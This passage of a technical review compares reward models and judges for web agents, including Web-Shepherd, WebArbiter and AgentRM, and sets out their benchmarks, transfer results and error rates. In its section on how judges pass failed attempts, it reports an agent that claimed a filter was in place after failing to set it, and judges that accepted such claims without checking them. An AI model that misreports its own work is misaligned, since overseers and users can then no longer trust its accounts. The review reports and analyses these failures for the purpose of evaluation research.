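Only the loss in new domains is clearly larger than noise. When given a list, the 8B model scored actions in new domains as well as anywhere else in Mind2Web, so its weakness there seems to be in writing the list. However, the 3B model lost only 7.4 points in new domains and gained 10 on WebArena, so the evidence that list-writing declines more than scoring comes mainly from one model on one test set.

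A checklist can go wrong by including invented steps. One of the three most common errors that Kim and colleagues found was a checklist that assumed a filter the website didn't have. Another checklist required a visit to a customer reviews section that didn't exist. An action that works on the real site then earns no credit, because it makes no progress on the invented steps.

The supplied checklists may also inflate the scorer's results. In the training data, GPT-4o wrote each checklist after reading the expert's recording, so a test checklist made the same way would already contain the expert's plan.

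Prompted judges have the opposite weakness, in that they write good checklists but rank actions poorly. GPT-4o graded its own checklists at 4.16 out of 5 and those of the 8B Web-Shepherd at 3.91. Yet when it used its own checklists, GPT-4o ranked the expert's action first at every step in only 2.6% to 7.5% of tasks. A model that only wrote checklists scored 4.21, so a developer could use it to write the checklists and Web-Shepherd to score the actions.

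### Familiar mistakes and valid alternatives

The test websites were new to Web-Shepherd, but many of the wrong actions came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had also supplied rejected actions for training. The rest came from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model from the same family as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If GPT-4o-mini tends to click a search button before typing anything, Web-Shepherd's training data would include that mistake, and it could recognise the mistake on a new site.

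The same design puts some of the prompted judges at a disadvantage. To rank the expert's action first, GPT-4o-mini had to rate it above actions that it had proposed itself. Without a checklist, it did so on 5.8% to 15.5% of steps, below the 20% expected from random scoring. Ties between its coarse ratings may also have contributed to these low rates.

The thoughts attached to each action give the reward model another possible shortcut. A thought is the agent's stated reason for an action, and Web-Shepherd reads both. The human experts had not written any thoughts, so Kim and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B write them afterwards, using the expert's action and the page that followed. The models that proposed rejected actions could not see what would happen next. A reward model could learn to prefer thoughts that show hindsight, or simply the style of one author, a problem Fanconi and colleagues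 found in maths solutions.

A separate problem is that the rules meant to filter out valid actions the expert didn't take are sometimes too crude. If the expert scrolled, for example, any other kind of action counts as wrong, even a sensible search.

In *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 100 training pairs for a later model, WebArbiter, drawn from the WebPRM Collection, and found that 30 of the rejected actions were valid. Kim and colleagues added a manual check to the rules for WebRewardBench but not for the training data, so the test set probably has fewer such errors.

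### Scores or written judgments

Kim and colleagues also tested whether Web-Shepherd needs to write its assessments. They trained a second 3B model on the same data with the Bradley–Terry loss, the pairwise loss of T-REX applied to single actions. This model outputs only a score for each action. It did worse than the standard model, especially on WebArena, the only test set from outside Mind2Web. They found that it made poor use of the checklist and responded less to progress on the task. This may explain the weaker transfer, because a model that ignores the checklist has to rely on whatever separated good from bad actions on the training sites. The comparison covers one model size, and WebArena has only 20 tasks.

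### WebArbiter: comparing two actions in writing

*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) drops both the checklist and the absolute score. Its model reads two candidate actions and the agent's reasoning for each. It summarises the page, writes and weights criteria specific to this choice, compares the actions, and names the better one. To choose among several actions, a developer runs a series of these comparisons.

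Training uses about 30,000 pairs from the WebPRM Collection and has two stages:

- Distillation. OpenAI's o3 model writes a full comparison for each of 10,000 pairs, and a smaller Qwen model learns to reproduce it.
- Reinforcement learning. For the remaining pairs, the Qwen model writes its own comparisons. A verdict for the expert's action earns +1 and any other verdict earns −1. The model writes seven comparisons for each pair, and training strengthens those that did better than the group average.

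The second stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $R$ is the ±1 reward and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The last term penalises it for moving away from the distilled model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.001. WebArbiter is demonstration-trained, since the expert's choice decides every label, but its way of judging comes from o3. Some of its ability on new sites may therefore come from o3's general knowledge.

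### WebPRMBench and the return to chance

Zhang and colleagues also built a larger test, WebPRMBench, with 1,150 steps from four environments: 707 from Mind2Web, 212 from WorkArena, 201 from WebArena and 30 from AssistantBench. WorkArena covers office workflows in the ServiceNow software, and AssistantBench sets open-ended tasks on real websites. Neither WebArbiter nor Web-Shepherd was trained on WorkArena, WebArena or AssistantBench.

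For the new environments, the correct actions come from successful agent runs collected by Lù and colleagues. Annotators kept the shortest runs and cut out any detours, so the correct actions follow the most direct route. The rejected actions come from a wider group of models than before, including Claude, Gemini and Llama models. Reviewers removed any rejected actions that looked valid.

The table gives the percentage of steps on which the judge preferred the correct action to all four alternatives. Scoring the five actions at random would give 20%. Flipping a coin for each comparison would give 6%, because all four comparisons would have to favor the correct action.

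| Judge | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 73.7 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| WebArbiter 7B | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| WebArbiter 8B | 94.1 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 62.4 | 71.6 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 52.6 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 39.2 | 42.8 | 53.3 | 35.9 |

Web-Shepherd scored 95.7% on WebArena steps in its own benchmark but 43.9% here. The simulated sites are the same, so the difference must come from the steps, the rejected actions or the way the researchers ran the model. Having the model write its own checklist doesn't explain the drop, because it scored 94.2% that way in the earlier test. Unfamiliar wrong actions are a plausible cause, since most of the models that produced them did not contribute to its training data. On WorkArena it scored close to random. A competing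 model's developers produced these lower figures using different test steps, so the cause remains uncertain.

The checklist may also contribute to the errors. In one GitLab task, the agent had to create a milestone (a deadline for a set of work). The "Issues" menu led there directly, but Web-Shepherd ranked a detour higher because its checklist included looking under "Project information". In another task, the agent had to find a particular merge request (a proposed code change). Web-Shepherd gave credit for opening an unrelated one because the checklist item only required reviewing a merge request.

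WebArbiter 7B averaged 74.6% accuracy over the four environments and GPT-5 averaged 65.5%, but three quarters of that lead comes from Mind2Web. Across the 443 steps from the three new environments, WebArbiter was right on about 308 (69.5%) and GPT-5 on 300 (67.7%). Each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference is too small to separate the two models. AssistantBench has only 30 steps, so a single step changes its accuracy by 3.3 points, and its result deserves little weight on its own.

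WebArbiter scored 89.5% on Mind2Web but about 70% elsewhere, probably because it had learned something particular to Mind2Web, such as how crowd workers move through a site or how the thoughts were written. New websites alone don't explain the drop, since about 80% of the Mind2Web test steps belong to the cross-website and cross-domain splits, where the sites were also new. The Mind2Web steps don't seem to have been easier either, since GPT-5 did no better on them than elsewhere.

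### Which kind of training transfers

Zhang and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-7B model in several ways, which gives the best evidence on how the training objective affects transfer. The figures are again the percentage of steps on which the correct action ranked above all four others.

| Training | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 42.8 | 53.3 | 35.9 |
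| Verdicts only, no written reasons | 60.9 | 52.7 | 56.7 | 52.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | 35.8 | 33.6 | 37.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, with criteria in the prompt | 88.0 | 46.3 | 48.9 | 51.8 |
| Distillation without criteria, then reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
| Distillation with criteria (10,000 pairs) | 63.4 | 61.8 | 60.2 | 55.6 |
| Distillation with criteria, then reinforcement learning | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 |

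Reinforcement learning alone more than doubled the Mind2Web score but left the model worse than an untrained one on WebArena and AssistantBench. The version with the highest Mind2Web score, 94.3%, reached only 40% to 45% elsewhere. One would expect this from a model that had learned a shortcut in the Mind2Web pairs. A developer choosing among these versions by Mind2Web score, even on its held-out sites, would have picked one of the worst for other environments.

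Writing explicit criteria before judging helped most outside Mind2Web. With these criteria, reinforcement learning raised scores in every environment, including by 7 points on WebArena and almost 15 on WorkArena. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies whatever the model has already learned. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), which trains step-level judges for agents that call software tools, also found reinforcement learning promising outside the training distribution.

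Listing criteria does not prevent every mistake. On GitLab, an agent whose task was to see the user's to-do list could either click the link or hover over it. WebArbiter preferred hovering because it seemed safer, although hovering did nothing on that page. In a second case, an agent described its action as clicking "Set status" but gave the identifier of a different element. WebArbiter listed "correct element" among its criteria but relied on the agent's description without checking it against the page.

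The hovering mistake is a failure to predict what an action does. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* gives the judge this prediction, using an 8B world model that describes the page each action would open. The world model is trained to write descriptions that let another model distinguish the real next page from the page a different action would have opened. The researchers repeated the verdicts-only training from the table with a description added to each action. Accuracy rose from 60.9% to 89.4% on Mind2Web, from 52.7% to 69.2% on WebArena, from 56.7% to 70.0% on AssistantBench and from 52.9% to 62.3% on WorkArena.

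The world model had trained on WebArena pages, so the gain there is partly due to familiarity. Results also improved on AssistantBench and WorkArena, which were new to both models. This agrees with the two-shop example, in which the score for a click failed to transfer but a score for the resulting page would have worked. Descriptions also raised an untrained Qwen2.5-7B from 35.9% to 51.9% on WorkArena, so part of the benefit doesn't require demonstrations.

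### Better wrong actions and stronger starting models

Peng and colleagues checked WebArbiter's training pairs for the shortcut. Both actions used real elements on the page and were of the same type in only 24% of the pairs. In the others, a model could often pick the expert's action because the alternative referred to an element that wasn't on the page, or typed where the expert clicked.

The researchers replaced the rejected actions and kept the demonstrations. They used 854 successful recordings on the same 50 sites to map the elements on each site and the order in which people had used them. They then used this map to create believable mistakes, such as opening the 1984 film *Dune* when the user wants the 2021 version, or submitting a search before typing anything. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked each pair up to five times. The researchers discarded a pair only if the model rejected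 the expert's action every time, which removed 179 of 10,000 pairs. In a sample of 100 of the remaining pairs, 12 of the actions labeled wrong were valid, down from 30.

Peng and colleagues trained six Qwen models on either set of pairs, with written judgments but no reinforcement learning. They left Mind2Web out of the test because it resembles the training data. The figures below are averages over the other three environments.

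| Starting model | Untrained | WebArbiter's pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.3 | 43.5 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 55.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5 | 52.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.5 | 57.4 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.5 | 55.8 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.0 | 64.6 | 68.3 |

The new pairs did better with all six models, but giving AssistantBench's 30 steps a third of the weight in the average inflates some of the gains. For Qwen2.5-3B, five extra correct steps on AssistantBench account for 5.6 of the 7.8 points gained over WebArbiter's pairs, and the WebArena score did not change.

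The cause is also less clear than one might infer from the 24% figure. Peng and colleagues made a control set from single pages, without the map. It had the same high share of pairs with real elements and matching action types, but the 3B model trained on it reached only 42.0%, no better than with WebArbiter's pairs. Choosing believable mistakes seems to matter more than matching the action type.

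WebArbiter's pairs raised the scores of the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models by 6 to 11 points but added less than one point to either Qwen3.5 model. On WorkArena, they lowered the score of the 4B Qwen3.5 model by 6.1 points and the 9B by 3.3. Over three runs, the 9B model averaged 63.2% untrained, 64.1% with WebArbiter's pairs and 68.0% with the new pairs. The newer prompted judges scored in the same range, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 65.9% and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 68.7%.

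## Picking the best attempt in unfamiliar environments

Search experiments test whether an agent that follows the reward model's scores finishes its task, which the ranking tests can't show because they score one recorded step at a time. The reward model guides an agent through best-of-N or a similar search, and a script checks whether the task succeeded. The policy stays the same throughout, so researchers credit any rise in success to the reward model.

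### What search can measure

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at the cereal task, abandoning the cart four times and buying the cereal once. A reward model that scores each abandoned cart 0.93 and the purchase 0.95 picks the right attempt, as does one that scores them 0.05 and 0.95. Search depends only on the order of the scores, so the two models do equally well. However, a developer who counted every score above 0.5 as a success would get a false positive rate of 100% from the first model and 0% from the second. Search results also give no information about the reward model when all five attempts fail, because every choice gives the same result.

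Only the script checks whether the chosen attempt succeeded, so a rise in success doesn't show that a person would agree with the reward model's scores. The candidates also limit success, because a reward model can't choose to use the search box if the policy never proposes it.

Within these limits, the method can separate good scorers from bad ones. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), a different benchmark from the similarly named one by Lù and colleagues, used GPT-4o as the policy with every scorer on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of simulated websites where tasks often depend on images. Its search keeps a list of partial attempts and always continues from the one with the highest score. GPT-4o solved 34% of the tasks without search, and changing only the scorer improved results significantly. All five scorers were prompted judges, so the results support the method but don't show how well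 models trained on demonstrations transfer.

### AgentRM learns from outcomes

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, trained a reward model in three simulated environments and used it to pick attempts in six others. The training environments were WebShop (an online shop), ALFWorld (household chores described in text) and SciWorld (science experiments described in text). Training had three stages:

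1. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to imitate 3,138 expert recordings, which made it good enough to explore the environments.
2. This policy attempted 12,092 other tasks without expert recordings. For each task it built a tree of the situations it reached, and the environment scored the attempts that it completed.
3. A second Llama model learned to predict the average score that followed from each situation, by minimising the squared error.

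The tree in the second stage saves the policy from exploring the same failures repeatedly. From a situation $s$, it moves to the next situation $s_j$ that has the highest value of

$$V(s_j) + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{1 + N(s_j)}}$$

where $V$ is the average score so far and $N$ is the number of visits. The square root is larger for situations that the policy has rarely visited. When it reaches the edge of the tree, the policy samples five actions, merges duplicates and plays each remaining action through to the end. With $\hat{k}$ distinct actions, the value becomes

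$$V(s) \leftarrow \frac{V(s)\,N(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{\hat{k}} V(s_i)}{N(s) + \hat{k}}$$

Suppose the policy has visited a page of search results once and failed from there, so the page's value $V$ is 0 and its visit count $N$ is 1. The policy's five samples contain three distinct actions, which earn 1, 0.5 and 0 when played out. The page's value becomes $(0 + 1.5)/(1 + 3) = 0.375$ and its count becomes 4. The policy repeats this process 40 times for each task. Xia and colleagues discard situations with fewer than three visits because averages over so few visits are unreliable.

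The expert recordings influence which situations the reward model is trained on, but the environment supplies the labels. A purchase through the search box gets the full score even if no expert searched. AgentRM is therefore not demonstration-trained by the definition used here. It is a useful comparison because its labels avoid the main flaw of the WebPRM Collection, which marks some valid actions as wrong.

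### Moving between three environments

Xia and colleagues first fine-tuned either the policy or the reward model in one environment and measured best-of-5 performance in all three. The table gives the change in score, in points.

| Fine-tuned model | Trained on | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | WebShop | +3.6 | −34.3 | −44.4 |
| Policy | ALFWorld | −8.4 | +36.5 | −33.2 |
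| Policy | SciWorld | −42.7 | −35.1 | +20.9 |
| Reward model | WebShop | +9.0 | +5.7 | +16.3 |
| Reward model | ALFWorld | −2.1 | +7.0 | −0.1 |
| Reward model | SciWorld | 0.0 | +4.8 | +14.4 |

The fine-tuned policy lost between 8 and 44 points in every environment it had not trained on, while the reward model lost at most 2. According to Xia and colleagues, this is because fine-tuning a policy makes familiar sequences of actions more likely and suppresses unfamiliar ones that might also work, whereas a reward model learns how promising a situation is, which depends less on the exact wording of the actions.

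The experiment's design may explain part of the difference. The environments accept different commands, so a policy trained in one can learn to write commands that fail in another. A reward model only scores attempts and writes no commands. If it learned nothing useful, it would choose among the five attempts more or less at random and get the policy's average score, about what a single attempt would get on average.

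Results on maths and programming problems fit this explanation. Using AgentRM to pick among five solutions lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on school maths, and raised it by 0.8 points on harder maths and 0.6 points on programming contests. Xia and colleagues interpret the small changes as a sign that the model acquired general reasoning ability, but random picks could also produce small changes.

Still, the model trained on WebShop must be somewhat informative on SciWorld, since it raised results there by 16.3 points, more than the model trained on SciWorld itself did. It may have learned signs of failure that are common to many environments, such as an agent repeating itself.

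The ALFWorld model was the weakest source and did not help in either of the others. Xia and colleagues suggest this is because ALFWorld's training signal records only success or failure, while the other two environments give partial credit.

WebShop is the only website in the table, and neither of the models trained on other environments improved results on it. Transfer worked well from WebShop to text environments, but web agents need transfer in the opposite direction.

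### Six new environments

For the main test, Xia and colleagues trained one reward model on all three environments. The policy was a Llama-3-8B model they had not fine-tuned. "Greedy" in the table means one attempt in which the policy always takes its most likely output. The prompted judge is the same Llama model, instructed to choose the best of five attempts. Scores are mostly the average percentage of each task completed, though Maze counts only full successes.

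| Environment | Tasks | Greedy | Prompted judge, best-of-5 | AgentRM, best-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (in training) | 200 | 57.8 | 55.6 | 62.4 |
| ALFWorld (in training) | 134 | 51.1 | 59.0 | 67.7 |
| SciWorld (in training) | 90 | 48.5 | 29.3 | 50.1 |
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 112 | 52.1 | 58.3 | 70.6 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 20 | 22.5 | 20.3 | 30.0 |
| PDDL (planning games) | 60 | 37.7 | 22.9 | 33.3 |
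| Maze | 25 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| ToolQuery (looking up information with software tools) | 60 | 76.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| ToolOperation (editing to-do lists and spreadsheets) | 40 | 41.6 | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| Overall | | 52.7 | 52.1 | 61.5 |

The task-weighted average score across the six new environments, none of which is a website, rose from 50.7 to 60.5. Two thirds of that gain comes from BabyAI, which Xia and colleagues describe as similar to ALFWorld and SciWorld. Without BabyAI, the average rose from 50.0 to 55.0. The 28-point gain on Maze amounts to seven tasks.

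Best-of-5 did worse than the greedy attempt on PDDL. It needs varied attempts, so the policy has to sample less likely actions, and a sampled attempt may be worse on average than the greedy one. The scorer has to make up for this before best-of-5 can beat the greedy result. Results on PDDL improved as Xia and colleagues increased the number of attempts, up to 128. Scoring after every action and continuing only from the five best partial attempts raised the score to 41.4, above the greedy result.

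In a separate ranking test, the prompted judge did better than AgentRM on PDDL. Xia and colleagues took pairs of situations whose true progress differed by more than 0.3 and checked which one each scorer rated higher. The judge ranked 70.7% of PDDL pairs correctly and AgentRM 65.4%, yet the judge's picks scored about 10 points lower than AgentRM's in best-of-5. Pairs that far apart are easier to rank than five similar attempts, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to search results. Across the six new environments, AgentRM's ranking accuracy ranged from 57.9% to 94.7%, where guessing gives 50%, and it beat the judge in four of them.

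More varied training helped. In most of the nine environments, the combined reward model did better than models trained on WebShop, ALFWorld or SciWorld alone, though it probably also had more data, which may have contributed. With about 4,000 training situations, the combined model reached 57.6 overall, and its score kept rising as that number grew to 353,000.

The reward model relied mostly on the agent's actions. Removing both the agent's thoughts and the environment's responses from its input lowered the overall score only from 61.5 to 58.3, although Maze fell from 80 to 44. Relying on actions is less of a problem in text environments than it would be on the web. An ALFWorld command names the object and the place, so its effect is clear from the text. The text of a click gives only a button number, which is why scoring the click failed in the two-shop example.

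### Rewording the available actions

Xia and colleagues also tested whether agents had memorised ALFWorld's commands. They changed the list of available actions in four ways that kept the meaning the same, such as replacing "go to" with "move to" or putting the place before the object in "take". For a fifth variant, they removed all ALFWorld data from the training set and retrained the model, so it tests something other than memorisation of the commands.

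| Agent | Original success, % | Average over four rewordings, % | No ALFWorld training, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGym (fine-tuned on ALFWorld) | 61.9 | 37.5 | 5.9 |
| Agent-FLAN (fine-tuned on ALFWorld) | 67.2 | 38.2 | 1.5 |
| AgentRefine (fine-tuned on other tasks) | 44.8 | 50.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3-8B guided by AgentRM | 54.5 | 51.3 | 54.5 |

When the wording changed, the two policies fine-tuned on ALFWorld lost 24 and 29 points, while the agent guided by AgentRM lost 3. AgentRefine, which hadn't trained on ALFWorld, also did well without a reward model, so the stability may come from not fine-tuning the policy on ALFWorld rather than from the reward model.

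The last column probably doesn't test AgentRM. The result without ALFWorld data matches the original to one decimal place on both measures that Xia and colleagues report, but retraining a reward model would almost certainly change at least a few picks. They probably counted only the policy's training data, and this policy had none from ALFWorld to remove.

### Guided search on simulated websites

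The closest test of reward models trained on demonstrations on new websites uses WebArena-lite, a subset of 165 WebArena tasks on five sites. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the policy. At each step they sampled 20 responses, kept the five most frequent actions and carried out the one that Web-Shepherd scored highest. If two actions tied, they took the more frequent one.

An uninformative scorer does more harm here than in AgentRM's best-of-5 test. If 14 of the 20 samples are the correct click, the policy alone would choose it about 70% of the time, but a random choice among five distinct actions would choose it only 20% of the time. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to act as the judge without a checklist reduced the number of tasks solved from 39 to 26. With a checklist, the agent solved 40.

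Zhang and colleagues ran a similar search with WebArbiter, comparing the five actions in a knockout tournament. The table shows the number of tasks solved, calculated from the published percentages.

| Site | No search | Web-Shepherd 3B | Web-Shepherd 8B | WebArbiter 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 10 of 46 | 15 of 46 | 12 of 46 | 17 of 45 |
| Shop administration | 8 of 35 | 13 of 35 | 16 of 35 | 15 of 35 |
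| Reddit | 4 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 5 of 21 | 7 of 19 |
| GitLab | 11 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 13 of 32 | 14 of 30 |
| Map | 6 of 31 | 10 of 31 | 11 of 31 | 10 of 26 |
| All | 39 of 165 (23.6%) | 53 of 165 (32.1%) | 57 of 165 (34.5%) | 63 of 155 (40.6%) |

The 8B Web-Shepherd raised success from 23.64% to 34.55%. Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 23.48% to 40.52% for WebArbiter, using averages that give each site equal weight. They took the baseline and Web-Shepherd results from the earlier paper, which used 165 tasks, but their own percentages imply only 155. If WebArbiter had failed all ten missing tasks, its success rate would be 38.2%. It would then lead Web-Shepherd by six tasks, which is too few to show which model is better.

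*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large a gain has to be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. They ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks with and without written guidance on how to do them, allowing 25 steps per task. With guidance, the outcome improved on 20 tasks and worsened on 14, a net gain of six. A paired test gave $p = 0.39$, so chance could easily explain the gain. If 34 tasks had also changed outcome in Web-Shepherd's experiment, its net gain of 18 would mean 26 improved and 8 worsened. Chance would produce a gap that large about 0.3% of the time, so Web-Shepherd's overall improvement is probably real.

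The automatic checker is another source of error. Gan and colleagues reviewed attempts it had marked as failures and found 9 to 14 real successes in each of four settings. They didn't review the attempts it had passed, so any false positives remain. With the wrongly failed attempts corrected, the gain from guidance fell from eight tasks to six with 25 steps and rose from zero to three with 15 steps. A gain of one or two tasks on a single site is therefore very weak evidence of improvement.

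Most of Web-Shepherd's improvement came from two sites. The 8B model gained eight tasks on shop administration and five on the map, but only two each on shopping and GitLab and one on Reddit. The training sites included shops, yet the model gained far more on shop administration than on shopping, so similarity to the training sites doesn't explain the pattern. Zhang and colleagues point out that administration tasks follow standard patterns, which suit a checklist.

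The results are most consistently weak on GitLab. Kim and colleagues also used Web-Shepherd's written feedback to make the agent revise its actions, which raised overall success to 26.7% with the 3B model and 27.9% with the 8B. Another version, trained with one rejected action per expert action instead of four, reached 24.8% in search. All three setups solved 11 GitLab tasks, the same number as the 3B model in ordinary search and the agent with no help. WebArbiter also gained least on GitLab, at 12 points, compared with 16 to 20 elsewhere.

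Zhang and colleagues attribute Web-Shepherd's difficulty to GitLab tasks having several equally good routes. This fits the milestone example, where the checklist favoured a detour over a direct link. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may rarely have proposed a useful action on GitLab, which no scorer could fix. The success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. Testing an oracle that always chose the best of the five candidates would help by showing how much a better scorer could gain.

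Kim and colleagues checked whether Web-Shepherd's scores were related to success by subtracting the average score of each attempt's earlier steps from the score of its last step. Attempts with a larger rise at the end succeeded more often with the 3B Web-Shepherd, while the prompted GPT-4o-mini showed no clear relationship. This is evidence that Web-Shepherd's scores are related to the outcome on unseen sites. But the subtraction removes each attempt's overall score level, so the result doesn't give a threshold for calling an attempt successful or the error rates of such a threshold.

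## Comparing verdicts with human success labels

To measure these error rates, researchers need attempts that people have judged. Two benchmarks provide them for websites and one for desktop programs. Nearly all the scorers in these studies are prompted judges, and the only trained reward model learned from GPT-4o's verdicts rather than from demonstrations.

### One judge on five web benchmarks

Lù and colleagues built AgentRewardBench from 351 tasks, with 100 each from WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena++ (a harder version of WorkArena, with several sub-tasks per request), 33 from AssistantBench and 18 from WorkArena. Agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL attempted the tasks. Llama 3.3 can't read images, so its agent wasn't run on VisualWebArena, and it timed out on two other tasks, which left 1,302 attempts. Six researchers who study web agents recorded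 whether each attempt succeeded, whether it had unwanted side effects and whether the agent got stuck in a loop.

Two annotators labeled the GPT-4o agent's attempts on WebArena and agreed on success in 89.3% of cases. The other three agents' attempts, and all attempts on the other four benchmarks, had only one annotator.

All 12 judges were prompted models. Most read the agent's actions and stated reasons at every step, and the final page as a screenshot or an accessibility tree. Precision was the main measure because developers often train agents on the attempts that a judge passes, so false positives end up in the training data. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree had the highest precision, 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it passed were failures.

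The table breaks down that judge's results on the 1,106 test attempts. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and add up to the published totals.

| Benchmark | Attempts | True successes | Precision | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 108 | 8 (7%) | 77.8% (7 of 9) | 13% | 2% |
| VisualWebArena | 276 | 79 (29%) | 63.0% (68 of 108) | 14% | 20% |
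| WebArena | 310 | 119 (38%) | 70.2% (106 of 151) | 11% | 24% |
| WorkArena | 64 | 37 (58%) | 94.6% (35 of 37) | 5% | 7% |
| WorkArena++ | 348 | 52 (15%) | 63.0% (29 of 46) | 44% | 6% |
| All | 1,106 | 295 (27%) | 69.8% (245 of 351) | 17% | 13% |

Precision ranges from 63.0% to 94.6%, but it is a poor guide to how well the judge did on each benchmark. It was 63.0% on both VisualWebArena and WorkArena++, although the judge passed 20% of the failures on the first and only 6% on the second. The reason is the base rate. If $\pi$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $r$ the share of successes that the judge passes and $f$ its false positive rate, then

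$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Most of the gap in the judge's precision between WorkArena and WorkArena++ comes from how often the agents succeeded. Only 15% of the WorkArena++ attempts succeeded, so precision would have dropped from 94.6% to 69% even if the judge had made errors at the same rates as on WorkArena. The judge did get worse at recognizing successes, missing 44% of them on WorkArena++ compared with 5% on WorkArena.

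Agents tend to succeed less often on unfamiliar websites, which would lower the judge's precision even if its error rates stayed the same. At its overall error rates, precision would be about 41% for an agent that succeeds 10% of the time.

Some of the judges did little more than detect when an agent had run out of steps. Rosset and colleagues sorted all 1,302 attempts by how they ended. The agent stopped by itself in 595, and 52.4% of those were successes. It exceeded its step budget in the other 707, and 6.2% of those were successes. A rule that counted every attempt the agent ended itself as a success would have a precision of 52% and find 88% of the successes. NNetNav, a judge that reads summaries of how the page changed after each action, had a precision of 52.5% on the test attempts and found 82.4% of the successes.

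### How judges pass failed attempts

Lù and colleagues read through the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and describe four common types. Every example they give is a failed attempt that the judge marked as successful.

In a grounding mismatch, the agent misreads the page and the judge accepts its description. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one. The judge accepted this because it had no screenshot to check it against.

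Misleading reasoning is a false report about what the agent has done. An agent on WorkArena++ had to filter a list by an ID, failed several times, and then wrote that the filter was in place. The judge repeated the claim and marked the attempt successful.

The abandoned cart is an example of a missed instruction detail. According to the judge's output, the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal, although the agent's final message did not mention a purchase.

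The fourth type is a misunderstood action. A user wanted the minimum driving time from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to a nearby park. The agent found the time, but then used the action for reporting that a task is impossible, so the user got no answer. The judge passed the attempt because the time was on the screen.

A test with GPT-4o mini suggests that judges rely heavily on the agent's own account. When the judge saw only the agent's actions and reasons, not the final page, its precision was 60.7%. Adding the page's accessibility tree raised precision to 61.5%, and adding the screenshot instead raised it to 64.5%. The judge recognised 73.9% of successes without the final page, and more with either the tree or the screenshot.

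Side effects were much harder to judge. The experts found them in 72 of the test attempts. GPT-4o caught 66 of these, but it also reported side effects in roughly 790 attempts that had none.

### Desktop programs and single steps

*CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan, Qin and colleagues, 2025) contains 272 labelled attempts at tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that runs agents in desktop programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. The attempts came from seven agents, which had solved between 25.9% and 50.8% of OSWorld in various set-ups. The researchers chose 139 successes and 133 failures, leaving out attempts of 25 steps or more, tasks that no agent had solved, and tasks that at least eight of the ten agent set-ups had solved. Because about half of the attempts succeeded, a judge with the same error rates will have higher precision on this benchmark than on AgentRewardBench.

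Annotators also labelled 346 single steps. A step is correct if it makes success more likely:

$$p(\text{success} \mid o_{i+1}, a_i) > p(\text{success} \mid o_i)$$

$o_i$ is the screen before the action $a_i$, and $o_{i+1}$ is the screen after it. Annotators estimated this by eye and concentrated on difficult cases. They picked 182 helpful steps that were not the obvious choice and 164 harmful steps that looked reasonable. They mostly left out merely redundant steps, which are hard to identify reliably.

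These labels are a better test of a process reward model than the answer key for the Mind2Web rankings, because they don't depend on what a demonstrator did.

The researchers tested seven models with up to three prompts each. The table gives the results for judging whole attempts with the stricter of the two prompts for that task.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
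|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 59.6% | 31% | 50% |
| SE-WSM-7B | Same model, then 860 labelled attempts | 54.8% | 9% | 80% |
| GUI-OWL-7B | Same model, then training as an agent | 69.9% | 37% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | General | 75.4% | 18% | 31% |
| GUI-OWL-32B | Same model, then training as an agent | 73.2% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General | 76.5% | 21% | 26% |
| GLM-4.5V-106B | General | 80.1% | 17% | 23% |

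The more lenient prompt changed the balance of errors more than their number. With it, GLM-4.5V was 82.0% accurate, missing only 7% of the successes but accepting 29% of the failures as successes. Judging steps was harder, and the best single model judged 67.9% of them correctly, compared with 52.6% for calling every step correct.

SE-WSM-7B is the only trained reward model in the comparison. It was trained on GPT-4o's labels for 860 attempts by two agents at 43 Chrome tasks from OSWorld. Although it was not trained on demonstrations, it shows how a small model trained to judge in one setting can perform in others.

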